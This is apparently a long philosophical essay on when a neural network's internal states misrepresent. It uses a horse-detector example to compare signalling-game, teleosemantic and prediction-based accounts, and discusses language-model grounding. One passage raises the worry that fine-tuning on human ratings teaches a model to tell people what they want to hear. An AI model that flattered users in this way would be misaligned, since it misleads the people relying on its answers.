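If the lookout shows one lantern when the troops are coming by sea, anyone who relies on it will be more confident that the troops are coming by land. Skyrms counts this as misinformation, because the signal has raised the probability of a state that isn't the actual one.

Critics reply that a signal can be misleading without being false. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that misinformation in Skyrms's sense also occurs when a signal is merely vague. Suppose there are three equally likely routes and one lantern covers two of them. The lantern raises the probability of each of those two from a third to a half. Whichever one the troops take, the lantern has also made the other more probable, so it carries misinformation. But the natural reading of the signal is "one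 of these two routes", which is true.

Skyrms does have a notion of content that seems able to be true or false. He defines a signal's *propositional content* as the disjunction of all the states that it doesn't rule out. The foggy lantern rules out neither route, so it has no substantive content of this kind. Birch shows that when a signal does have such content, the content can never be false. It would be false only if the sender sent the signal in a state that the signal rules out, but on Skyrms's definition a signal rules out a state only if the sender never sends it in that state.

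The horse detector's firing makes a horse and a cow at night each about nine times as likely, so both have the same entry in Skyrms's list, +3.18 bits. The entry for every other possibility is minus infinity, so the propositional content is again "horse or cow at night".

Birch, drawing on Dretske, thinks we shouldn't relax the definition to let a signal mean "horse" if it makes a horse at least 0.9 likely. Suppose that one state makes a second 0.9 likely, and that the second makes a horse 0.9 likely. The first may make a horse only 0.81 likely, so it wouldn't mean "horse" even though each link met the threshold. This would be awkward for a deep network, which passes information through many such links.

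### The nearest ideal code

Birch's own proposal still requires certainty, but only in an idealised version of the system. At a *separating equilibrium*, each state has its own signal, which the sender sends in that state and no other. Birch suggests that a signal's propositional content is the information it *would* carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to how the system actually behaves. The foggy lookout's signalling is closer to the code that always pairs one lantern with land than to the reverse code. One lantern therefore means "land", and it is false when the troops come by sea.

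He tests the proposal on the Philip Sidney game, a biological model named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded soldier. A sender is either needy or healthy and can signal, which lowers its own fitness. A donor related to the sender can respond by giving up some of its water. The water helps a needy sender more, but a healthy one benefits too. For some values of these fitness losses and gains, there is an equilibrium in which needy senders always signal, healthy senders sometimes do, and donors respond only some of the time.

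Game theorists like to say that the healthy senders "lie". Skyrms's definitions don't support this, because the signal doesn't rule out either state. Birch's proposal supports it by taking the signal's meaning from a nearby separating equilibrium. If signalling reduced the sender's payoff somewhat more, it might be worthwhile only for needy senders, and the signal would then make it certain that the sender was needy. On Birch's proposal, the signal therefore already means "needy", and a healthy sender's signal is false.

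The proposal depends heavily on how we divide the world into states. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call on seeing a cheetah. The call is false on those occasions if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but true if "large cat" is a single state, in which case the monkeys may already be at a separating equilibrium. Likewise, if we divide the 1,000 images into horses and everything else, the horse detector's nearest ideal is to fire only for horses, so it is wrong about the ten cows, but if we divide them into "horse or cow at night" and everything else, it has already reached the ideal. Birch calls this the partition problem and admits that he can't solve it.

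He does mention one option, which is to treat two states as the same if they have identical payoffs under all circumstances. In nature this would probably divide the world too finely, because payoffs depend on very small differences. It seems more promising for a classifier trained on labelled pictures. Training reduces the loss, which here depends only on the network's output and the picture's label. A cow at night and a cow at noon have the same label, so they would count as one state. The network's representation then could not have the content "horse or cow at night", because that content splits the state in two.

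However, this solution gets its categories from the people who labelled the pictures. It also gives an odd result for a language model trained to predict the next word. The loss depends on the next word, so the rule would sort texts by that word. An internal state associated with the flat Earth could be wrong about the next word, but not about the shape of the Earth.

### What keeps a signal in use

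Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao begin with a different objection to informational content. If a receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act, the signals would still carry as much information about the world as they would in a perfect code. They therefore propose a second kind of content, *functional content*, which depends on why the sender and receiver keep using the signal. When a vervet gives the snake call, other monkeys run for cover in the trees, and this has been useful when there was a snake. So the call means "snake" even if most calls are false alarms.

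To calculate functional content, we first need a baseline. This is the average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and always performs whichever single act is best overall. Then, for each state in which the sender uses the signal, we ask whether the receiver's response gives both parties more than their baseline. If it doesn't, the state scores zero. If it does, and the receiver always responds to the signal in the same way, the score is

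x = P(state | signal) × (payoff in that state − baseline).

If the two parties gain different amounts, we use the smaller gain. We then divide each score by the total so that the scores add up to one. The content consists of the states with scores above zero.

Suppose the later layers of the image network output "horse" when the detector fires and "no horse" when it doesn't, and that a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without the detector, the best policy would be to output "no horse" every time, which is right for 900 of the 1,000 images. The table compares this network with one trained to find large animals, using the same images, 40 of which show cows in daylight.

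| | Trained to find horses | Trained to find large animals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Payoff when the detector fires for a horse | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff when it fires for a cow at night | 0 | 1 |
| Functional content | Horse | Horse or cow at night |
| False firings | 10 | 0 |

This view avoids a drawback of the communicative view. Functional content depends on what stabilised the signal's use inside the network, so the stud farm's and the road authority's copies of the detector have the same content. A third copy that nobody uses has that content too, and it can also misrepresent a cow.

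However, Shea and colleagues assign functional content only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. If the earlier layers could have learned not to fire for cows at night, the network would have done better, so it wasn't at an equilibrium. Strictly speaking, the detector would then have no functional content. The same problem arises in the foggy lantern case, unless the lookout could not have done better. A defender of the account has to say that the earlier layers had no way to separate these cows from horses, or that the network had too few distinct signals to give the cows one of their own.

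Shea and colleagues discuss a game with three states but only two signals. The sender uses one signal for the first two states, and the receiver's response to it earns 7 in the first state and 4 in the second. The baseline is also 4, so only the first state counts towards the signal's content. The signal therefore seems to be false whenever the sender uses it in the second state, although Shea and colleagues present a later example as their first case of false content.

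In that later example, high-quality males always give a costly display and low-quality males sometimes do. Females accept half of the males that display. A female benefits from mating with a displaying male only if he is of high quality, so the display means "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male gives it.

The account can give surprising results when signalling greatly reduces fitness. In some versions of the Philip Sidney game, the signals track need perfectly but reduce fitness so much that both parties would be better off without them. The parties do no better than the baseline in any state, so the signals have no functional content. On Birch's proposal, they would still mean "needy". Shea and colleagues suggest that a different baseline might help, but leave the problem open.

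### Layers as senders and receivers

We can divide any trained network between two layers. The earlier layers turn images into activations, much as a sender's rule turns states into signals, and the later layers turn activations into outputs. Training adjusts the weights on both sides to reduce the same loss, which gives the two sides what game theorists call perfect common interest. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes an explicit version of this condition, in which two artificial agents always receive the same reward.

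Researchers train pairs of networks to play signalling games. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), one network receives an input and sends a sequence of integers, and a second network uses the sequence to pick out that input from several distractors. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes how gradient-based training, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, optimises a sender and a receiver together. The sender and receiver in this work are separate agents, not layers of one network. But if training adjusts both together for a common goal, it is hard to see why they should count as communicating while two halves of a single network should not.

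Receivers in traditional signaling models learn a response to each whole message and ignore its parts. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes receivers that use the parts, and speculates that a more sophisticated one might be interpretable as a neural network with many hidden layers. This is relevant to the horse detector, which may be one direction in a vector that carries a lot of other information.

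A shared loss also rules out the most vivid examples of false signals. Healthy senders and low-quality males benefit from misleading others, but an earlier layer can't benefit at a later layer's expense if both are trained on the same loss. False signals inside such a network would have to be mistakes rather than lies, perhaps caused by limited capacity or unfamiliar images. This may not hold for networks whose parts have competing training objectives.

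Godfrey-Smith distinguishes signals from cues. The use of a signal affects how the sender produces it, whereas a cue, such as the clouds people use to predict the weather, doesn't change to suit its users. By this test, the horse detector is a signal if the later layers use it, because training adjusted the earlier layers according to the results of that use. But if a researcher attaches a probe to the finished network, the detector is only a cue for the probe. The same is true of the road authority's alarm.

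Some signals coordinate actions without describing the world. Godfrey-Smith's example is a cox calling the stroke for two rowers. The cox has no private knowledge to pass on, and it doesn't matter when the rowers pull as long as they pull together. Some activity in a network may coordinate later processing in this way, and if so, it can't misrepresent anything.

### Where one part ends and the next begins

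Godfrey-Smith thinks that common interest is less of a problem within organisms than between them, but that the parts are harder to separate. In all but very simple or modular systems, each process uses the activity of the processes before it, and there is no clean boundary between the sender and the sign. A network's layers seem similar, since the previous layers produce each layer's activations and the next layer uses them to produce its own.

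In neuroscience, Rosa Cao's *Signaling in the Brain* (2014) asks which parts of the brain are the senders and receivers. Neurons are the default candidates, but synapses fit the sender-receiver model better, and glia (brain cells other than neurons) may also send signals. In an artificial network, the candidates include single units, whole layers and groups of layers. A ten-layer network can be divided into an earlier and a later part in nine places, and each division gives a different sender and receiver with the same overall behaviour. If the horse detector is in the sixth layer, it is a signal when the division comes right after that layer, but only a step inside the sender when the division comes later.

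Cao has also argued that a receiver of meaningful signals must be able to use them to obtain rewards from its environment and have some flexibility in how it responds. She concludes that signalling between single neurons is only weakly meaningful, and that representing the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, considers it too simple to attribute meaning only to high levels of the brain and describe low levels purely by quantities of information. If Cao is right, the layer right after the horse detector is a poor candidate for a receiver, because it responds in a fixed way and the loss measures the output of the whole network. A better candidate would be everything between the detector and the output, or perhaps the whole network.

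In *Information and the Brain*, McGinn rejects the whole approach. He thinks that sending a message requires knowledge and an intention to convey it, so neurons don't send messages. He may be right about messages in the ordinary sense. But the calculation of functional content doesn't depend on the sender's knowledge or intentions, so McGinn would need a separate argument that a signal sent without them can't be false.

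The baseline makes talk of senders and receivers more informative than a redescription of one mathematical function as two applied in turn. Researchers could replace the detector's activity with a constant, retrain the later layers to do as well as possible without it, and measure how much performance falls. If performance doesn't fall, the network can perform as well without the detector, however well it correlates with horses. If performance does fall, they can check which images account for the loss. This tests the detector's contribution to performance under one chosen division of the network, but it doesn't show that the division is the only correct one.

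### Signalling without correction

On the middle position, whether the horse detector misrepresents the ten cows therefore depends on whether the network's payoffs distinguish cows from horses. If training penalised the network for confusing the two, and no available change would have prevented the confusion, the functional account implies that the detector misrepresents the cows. If training rewarded the network equally for both, the detector represents them correctly. Birch's proposal gives the first result if we use payoffs to divide the images into horses and everything else, and the second if we use them to divide the images into large animals and everything else, but he doesn't claim that payoffs always provide the right division.

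These standards involve a sender, a signal and a receiver, but it would be misleading to call them communicative norms. The riders waiting for Revere's signal could complain that the lookout had shown the wrong number of lanterns, but nothing in a later layer treats the horse detector's firing as incorrect. Training changes the weights of both the detector and the later layer because the loss is high, and neither corrects the other.

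Defenders of the communicative view, such as Brandom, could object that a high loss makes a result bad without making the signal incorrect. Shea and colleagues allow that functional content may be a precursor to real semantic properties and not an example of them. Even if we accept it as genuine content, it seems to depend mostly on the payoffs. Ruth Millikan's theory, which uses producers and consumers instead of senders and receivers, relies more explicitly on the history that gave a representation its function.

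## The view that training supplies the standard

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we say it has failed. Teleosemantic theories extend this idea to representation. On these theories, a state gets its content from what selection or learning shaped it to do, and it can be wrong because it can fail to do it. If training shaped the horse detector to fire for horses, the detector is wrong about the ten cows at night, even if nobody checks.

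### What a heart is for

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve Petersen explains why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive by circulating blood, which is why animals have hearts today, while the noise contributed nothing. John Wentworth concludes that, to find out what an activation vector represents, machine learning researchers would need to know what training optimised it for as well as when it fires.

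This idea is hard to state precisely. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an awkward case in which a man grips a pole and the electric current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is not the grip's function. Most defenders of teleosemantics therefore appeal specifically to selection. Karen Neander defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them, so a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin may still have the function of secreting it.

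Someone who holds the communicative view might object that this account only describes the past, and that nothing follows about what a gland or a neuron *ought* to do. Defenders of teleosemantics generally agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat functional norms as descriptive, like statistical norms. They aim to explain the difference between working and malfunctioning, which doesn't depend on anyone drawing it. If misrepresentation also requires breaking a rule that binds somebody, they haven't explained misrepresentation.

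The selection need not be natural selection. David Papineau appeals to learning, and Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it keeps some things and discards others, even if it copies nothing. This matters for neural networks because they have no ancestors in the ordinary sense.

### Flies, pellets and small dark things

A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. Usually this is a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The same state occurs in its visual system both times, and the three best-known versions of teleosemantics differ on whether that state misrepresents the pellet.

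Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer of the representation, here the parts of the frog that snap and digest. In the past, those parts could do their jobs only when the state coincided with food, so the state represents food and misrepresents the lead pellet, even though the frog's eye can't tell the two apart. In a 1989 paper, Millikan claimed that how a system produces a representation is irrelevant to the representation's content.

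Dretske's strict definition of information left no room for error, but he later proposed that a state represents whatever evolution or learning recruited it to indicate. Once the state has that function, it can fail to perform it. But he noticed a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards the oxygen-free sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions. But the magnets indicated these conditions only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. We could equally well call *that* their function, in which case there is no error, because they correctly indicate the direction of the bar magnet's field. In the same way, the function of the frog's state could be to indicate flies or to indicate small dark moving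 things.

Dretske responded in 1986 by restricting determinate content to creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If a creature can learn to detect food by sight, smell, sound and any number of other cues, its state can't represent any fixed list of those cues. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. The restriction also seems to rule out errors in innate perception, and by 1988 Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

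For Neander, a state represents what natural selection shaped it to respond to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives her example of toads, whose perceptual states represent small, dark, moving things because responding to them helped toads catch flies. On this view, the frog's state is correct about the pellet, but it would be wrong if brain damage made it fire for something large and pale. Neander's account of content fits how neuroscientists explain what the cells respond to, though Millikan's seems better for explaining why snapping kept frogs alive.

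### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a version that suits systems that learn. It starts with what the whole system achieves. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and in many conditions, and it keeps doing so because it gets food. Shea would call reaching the feeder one of the squirrel's *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, explains that this history of stabilisation gives a non-arbitrary way to distinguish successes from accidents. An outcome is a success if outcomes of the same kind helped create or reinforce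 the behaviour that produced it.

Shea then asks how the system manages it. Some of its internal states may correlate with conditions outside, as the frog's state correlates with flies. Others may stand in a *structural correspondence* to the world, meaning that relations among the states mirror relations among things outside. Rats, for example, have place cells, each most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. On some models of route-planning, the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal before it moves.

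A correlation or correspondence fixes content only if it helps explain how the system performs its task functions. The state then represents the condition it correlates or corresponds with, and it misrepresents when that condition doesn't hold. If someone builds a wall between two places in the rat's enclosure while the connection between the two cells stays strong, the rat will misrepresent the places as adjacent, and this will explain why it runs into the wall. Catching nutritious things stabilised the frog's snapping, and catching black things as such did not, so the snap fails when it catches a pellet.

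Structural correspondences are easy to find, and the requirement that the system exploit the relation rules out many of them. Williams points out that distances between points in the activation space of a frog's neurons might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how frogs catch flies. The relative hues of a person's neurons might also mirror something, but presumably no process in the brain responds to them.

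Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, argues that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who aligns the compass rose on a map of Toronto the wrong way round will fail to find their way as robustly as other people succeed, but they still have a map. Shea could reply that the map gets its content from the people who made it and used it properly. This reply is less convincing for an internal state that has only ever led to failure, but it is hard to see how training could produce such a state unless it rewarded the failures.

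### Whether gradient descent selects parts

Training an image classifier usually means adjusting a single set of weights many times to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Let *r* be the horse detector's response to an image, and let *w* be a weight that affects the output only through the detector. In plain gradient descent, each step changes *w* by

Δw = −η Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂rᵢ) × (∂rᵢ/∂w),

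where the sum runs over the training images and η sets the size of the step. The first factor is the change in the loss on image *i* for a slightly stronger response from the detector. The second is the change in that response for a slightly larger *w*. Nothing in the formula refers to horses. If the later layers ignore the detector on some image, the first factor is zero, and the image has no influence on *w* at all.

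So training changes the detector only through its effect on the total loss. A heart is similar, since it affected reproduction only through the survival of a whole animal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein consider a difference between evolution and training, which is that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights toward lower loss. They think this is irrelevant because both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

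A more serious difference is that gradient descent works on one detector at a time, with no rivals. Animals with better hearts, by contrast, lived alongside animals with worse ones and had more offspring. The gradient measures how the loss would change if the detector were slightly different, but these alternative detectors never exist. Anyone who thinks that selection requires actual competitors should probably deny that it occurs in gradient descent. Shea's account avoids the issue because it requires only feedback that stabilises some ways of behaving over others.

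Even if gradient descent can select parts, it need not have selected every part that researchers find interesting. A direction in activation space might correlate with horses because of the network's random initial weights, and survive because it made no difference to the loss. It would then have no function, like the thump of a heart, and so could not misrepresent anything. Redundant states are a harder case. If two states both fire for horses, removing one may hardly change the loss, just as a person can live with one kidney. Each kidney still has a function because of what kidneys did in the past. Similarly, a spare horse detector has a function only if it helped reduce the loss at some point in training.

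Some parts may also lose their functions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network that learned modular addition, arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised examples, then learned a general method, and finally removed the components it had used to memorise. Halfway through the change, those components were like an emu's wings, which no longer have the function of flight. Some philosophers handle such cases by basing function only on recent selection. If so, we might have to look at a particular stretch of training to find out what a network's state is for.

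### The horse detector, trained twice

Suppose the network outputs a 91% probability of "horse" when the detector fires and 1% when it doesn't. The loss on each image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. We can compare a detector that fires only for horses with one that also fires for cows at night, using two training sets. The first has 100 horses and 890 other images, none of which show cows at night. The second adds ten images of cows at night, labelled "not a horse".

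| Training images | Total loss if the detector fires only for horses | Total loss if it also fires for cows at night |
|---|---|---|
| No cows at night | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Ten cows at night | 18.6 | 42.5 |

Without the cows, the two detectors have the same loss, so training could not have favoured either. Fodor therefore said that training links a state to "horse or cow at night". Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that functions depend on what did happen. Horses were present every time the detector lowered the loss, and no cow at night contributed, so we can explain why training kept the detector without mentioning cows. But the same hundred images also contained long faces and horse-shaped outlines. To prefer "horse", defenders need to say that the outputs were right because the animals were horses, just as snapping benefited the frog because the flies were food.

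In a classifier trained on labelled images, that explanation involves people. The output "horse" lowered the loss because an annotator had written "horse", and the annotator wrote that because the animal was a horse. A communicative norm therefore helped give the detector its function. But it doesn't follow that the norm now determines whether the detector is correct. As with SmartCredit's score, the history stays the same whatever people later believe.

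The verdict is easier for Millikan and Shea when the training set includes the ten cows. The detector lowered the loss on horses and raised it on the cows, so training kept it because of the horses and despite the cows. This explanation also avoids a difficulty for functional content in signalling games, which strictly requires an equilibrium. It doesn't require one, just as a heart can have the function of pumping blood even if a better heart was possible.

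For this loss, each image pushes the detector's response up or down by the gap between the network's probability and the right answer. A horse pushes it up by about 0.09 and a cow pushes it down by about 0.91, so a hundred horses and ten cows push equally hard, by about 9.1 in each direction. If the earlier layers respond to these cows as they do to horses, every available change affects all 110 images alike, so the pushes cancel and training leaves the ten errors in place.

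This balance suggests another reading, in which the detector's firing means "there is a 91% chance of a horse". That estimate is well calibrated, and firing at one cow doesn't make it false. Millikan could answer that the consumer benefited from the firings only when there was a horse. But if the later layers rely on finer differences in how strongly the detector fires, it is harder to dismiss the idea that the content is graded.

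On Dretske's theory, a state can be recruited to indicate only what it does indicate, and on his strict definition, it indicates horses only if every firing during training coincides with a horse. The detector meets this condition if the training set contains no cows at night, but not if it contains ten. Penalising the errors therefore seems, unexpectedly, to take away the content "horse", unless Dretske can set the night images aside as abnormal conditions. Neander's theory probably gives the same content in both cases, because the detector responds to an appearance that horses share with these cows.

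| | Trained without cows at night | Trained with ten, each penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan and Shea | Horse, if being a horse explains the correct outputs | Horse |
| Dretske, with strict indication | Horse, or horse or cow at night | Horse or cow at night |
| Neander | Horse-like appearance | Horse-like appearance |

### The next word or the world

A language model trained only on text may seem to have no function that concerns horses. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrate the worry with a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller deny that it could learn what "coconut" means from the messages alone.

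Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that such a model's states can nevertheless have intrinsic content. They say a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected the state because this information helped. The information may reach the model through a long causal chain. People write about coconuts partly because they see and eat them, so text carries information about coconuts. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. Williams is more cautious about this route because people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false.

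The selection requirement is harder to meet. Developers usually first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A false sentence serves this purpose as well as a true one if people are likely to write it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says it is difficult to identify a function involving the world in this stage of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model to be helpful, harmless and accurate. States that help produce true answers then persist because they carry information about the world.

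However, the reward in fine-tuning often comes from people's ratings, or from a second network that imitates them. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the sceptical thought that such training teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear. The comparison with the frog then works against Coelho Mollo and Millière, because a pellet that looks like a fly still doesn't nourish the frog, while a false answer that convinces the raters gets the same reward as a true one. They could reply that raters accept most true answers because those answers are true, so truth is still part of the explanation. This reply seems more plausible for questions whose answers raters can look up than for questions on which raters share a mistaken belief.

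Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction can be enough in narrow domains. A model that predicts moves in a board game may come to track the board because this helps it predict. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about text in general, arguing that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. A state could have the function of tracking the world even though the whole model has the function of predicting text, just as a heart pumps blood as a means to survival.

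Williams tests this idea on structural correspondences. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that terms for colours people perceive as similar tend to produce similar activity in text-only models. But the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" also has a structure that resembles that of the colours. The model may exploit the correspondence with word use, in which case the match with the colours themselves is a side effect.

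To decide between such readings, Williams first asks whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relation. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector in certain layers. When the researchers added the vector from the Poland question to a state that would otherwise have led to "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The result is tentative evidence that the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector affects the output, but it does not show whether the relation represents a fact about governments or a habit of writers.

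The standard that training supplies depends on what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it, and a model continues to answer "Warsaw". On Williams's view, the model succeeds if its task is to predict likely text, but fails if it was fine-tuned for truth. Yet a predictive model may work out the real capital as an intermediate step and then adjust its answer, for example to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. That intermediate state could be wrong about Poland even if the output was a good prediction.

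Williams proposes an experiment to test which correspondence a model exploits. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital, so the pattern of co-occurring words differs from the real pattern of capitals. Researchers could change a model's activations to match the pattern of capitals more closely, and separately change them to match the pattern of co-occurring words. If one change improves the model's performance at its task more than the other, that is evidence that the model exploits the corresponding pattern. For a model that has only learned to predict text, better performance should mean predicting the text better.

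Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this. They moved two models' internal states away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true location, and the models became much worse at naming its country. But they scored the models against the correct answers, although neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback. They also didn't run the comparison with word statistics. The experiment is evidence that the models use something aligned with geography, but it leaves open whether training gave that state a geographical function.

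Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection between a representation and things in the world is what matters here, but considers the problem unsolved. Giving a model the ability to see or act wouldn't automatically solve it. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. This applies to both the horse detector and a chatbot.

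### Whether history leaves the content open

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* names indeterminacy of function as the main objection to these theories. Fodor argued for it using the example of a frog that catches flies. If all the small dark moving things around the frog are flies, natural selection will favour the frog whether we describe it as catching flies or as catching small dark moving things. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, many philosophers have tried to answer Fodor, and the consensus seems to be that nobody has a convincing solution.

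A network has a similar problem because its training set is finite. "Horse" fits the hundred training images, but so does a list of their hundred pixel patterns, much as plus and quus fit the same past sums. Loewer's objection to Dretske applies especially well here, since training normally stops on a known date. Defenders can say that the list doesn't explain anything. The images got the same label because they all showed horses, and this also explains why a detector trained on some of them works on new images. But if every horse in the training set stood on grass, a detector for large animals on grass might have done equally well, and the explanation of its success could mention the grass.

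An engineer can rule out some of these alternatives by adding training data, which a biologist studying frogs cannot do. Adding ten cows at night separated "horse" from "horse or cow at night", and adding horses on sand would rule out alternatives involving grass. No finite set will rule out every alternative, but the remaining ones may be too contrived to worry about. The right content may also be unfamiliar. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may have partly "alien" contents, because their training is so unlike our own learning. If so, some apparent errors may come from our expectation that a state follows the boundary between horses and cows.

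### A network produced by chance

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce a perfect physical duplicate of him. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson does, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped any of his states. On a strictly historical theory, he has no beliefs and can't be wrong about anything, at least at first. Many people find this hard to accept.

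In the machine version, a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights as those of the trained horse network, which has 150,000 weights stored in 16 bits each. This is possible in principle, though the chance is one in a number with about 722,000 digits. The two networks would respond identically to all 1,000 images. If training supplies the standard, the trained network misrepresents ten cows, while the random one misrepresents none.

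By contrast, a copy that an engineer makes of the trained network has its weights because training produced them in the original, so it plausibly inherits the original's functions, as a heart inherits its function from earlier hearts in its lineage. An unused copy can therefore still be wrong, as on the functional account of signals.

Defenders often accept the verdict on Swampman. Whether someone has sunburn likewise depends on whether the sun caused the redness, not just on the state of the skin. As Landau and Keren report, Shea agrees that Swampman would have no settled contents to begin with, but holds that his states would acquire them as he learned from feedback and his successes stabilised. This softens the result for Swampman, but not for a random network whose weights nobody ever updates. On this view, such a network could sort horses from cows for years without representing either.

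This view also creates a practical difficulty for researchers, who usually study a finished network. On this view, two networks with identical weights can differ in what they get wrong, so researchers would need to know the training data, the loss and perhaps the order of training before they could call an activation an error. These records may be incomplete or private.

One commenter on Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue thinks optimisation doesn't supply the standard for misrepresentation. A person can mistake a comet for a star even though telling them apart never mattered to anybody's evolutionary fitness. Millikan could reply that natural selection gave people a general ability to learn new categories, and that this ability passes functions on to the states it produces. The commenter would still prefer to ask what the observer expects to happen next. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse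 will expect to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and that expectation can be wrong whatever its history.

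## The view that a system's own predictions and corrections supply the standard

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve Petersen requires that a state be wrong "by its own lights", which rules out any standard that comes from an interpreter. A standard based on training history needs no interpreter, but it makes error depend on events that may have left no trace in the finished network. Another option is to base the standard on what the system does after the state fires. The system may make a prediction that fails, register the failure, and change so that it fails less often.

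### What the torch shows

A commenter on the dialogue proposed the simplest version, which is to ask what the observer expects to happen next. On this view, when a horse neuron fires for a cow at night, the firing is a mistake if and only if it causes bad predictions, such as a confident prediction that a torch will reveal a horse. If the firing leads instead to a prediction of "50% chance of brown fur, 50% chance of white-and-black spots", the neuron may just mean "horse or cow at night".

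This gives the disjunction problem a practical answer, because the two candidate contents lead to different predictions. Another commenter on the same dialogue suspects that all beliefs are really about how past and present observations bear on future ones. John Wentworth replies that this is much closer to his view, and that he and Petersen occasionally argue about it.

This test doesn't apply to the horse detector as it stands, because a network that labels single images predicts nothing about the next image. Suppose instead that the network processes video and predicts each frame from the earlier ones. The detector fires at a dark shape and the network predicts a brown coat and a mane, but then a light comes on and shows horns and patches. A computer can measure the mismatch pixel by pixel without anyone judging what animal is there.

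It is less clear what makes a prediction bad. Suppose that whenever the detector fires, the network predicts a horse with a well-calibrated probability of 91%. If a prediction is bad whenever the less likely outcome occurs, the detector is wrong about the ten cows, but an honest forecaster who gives a 9% chance of rain is also wrong whenever it rains. If a prediction is bad only when its probability is miscalibrated, the detector misrepresents none of the cows. The commenter's example avoids this problem because its observer is confident.

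### Registering the failure

A prediction can fail without the system registering it. Fodor, Dretske and Millikan try to explain how a representation can be wrong, but Krystyna Bielecka's *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019) objects that they don't explain how the system could detect the error. Bickhard builds detection into his theory by basing representation on interaction. On his account, the most basic representations indicate what the system can do in its present situation. For example, someone walking downstairs in the dark may step down for a last stair that isn't there. Their internal indication that they could step down was false even before they moved. When their foot hits the floor early, the indication is also falsified *for them*, because the interaction didn't go as indicated.

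Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that we can't make sense of rational agents without appealing to misrepresentation. In their example, Alice waits for the 9:05 bus to her university, not knowing that the service was cancelled the day before. A rational agent who represents her situation well enough will choose means that are likely to work. Alice is rational but has chosen means that won't work, so she must be misrepresenting her situation. The same reasoning applies to a dog that digs for a bone its owner has taken away. This explanation works even if nobody corrects Alice or the dog. However, the argument starts from agents with goals, and it isn't obvious that an image classifier has any.

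Bielecka and Miłkowski use learning to extend the argument to processes inside an agent. They think learning from mistakes requires representation, because we explain growing success by growing accuracy, though they accept that simple tracking, such as a cell's movement along a chemical gradient, may not. They also distinguish two ways a control system can adjust its internal model. It can use negative feedback, which needn't be sensitive to what the model represents, or it can check the model for consistency with several sources of feedback, which implies sensitivity to the model's accuracy.

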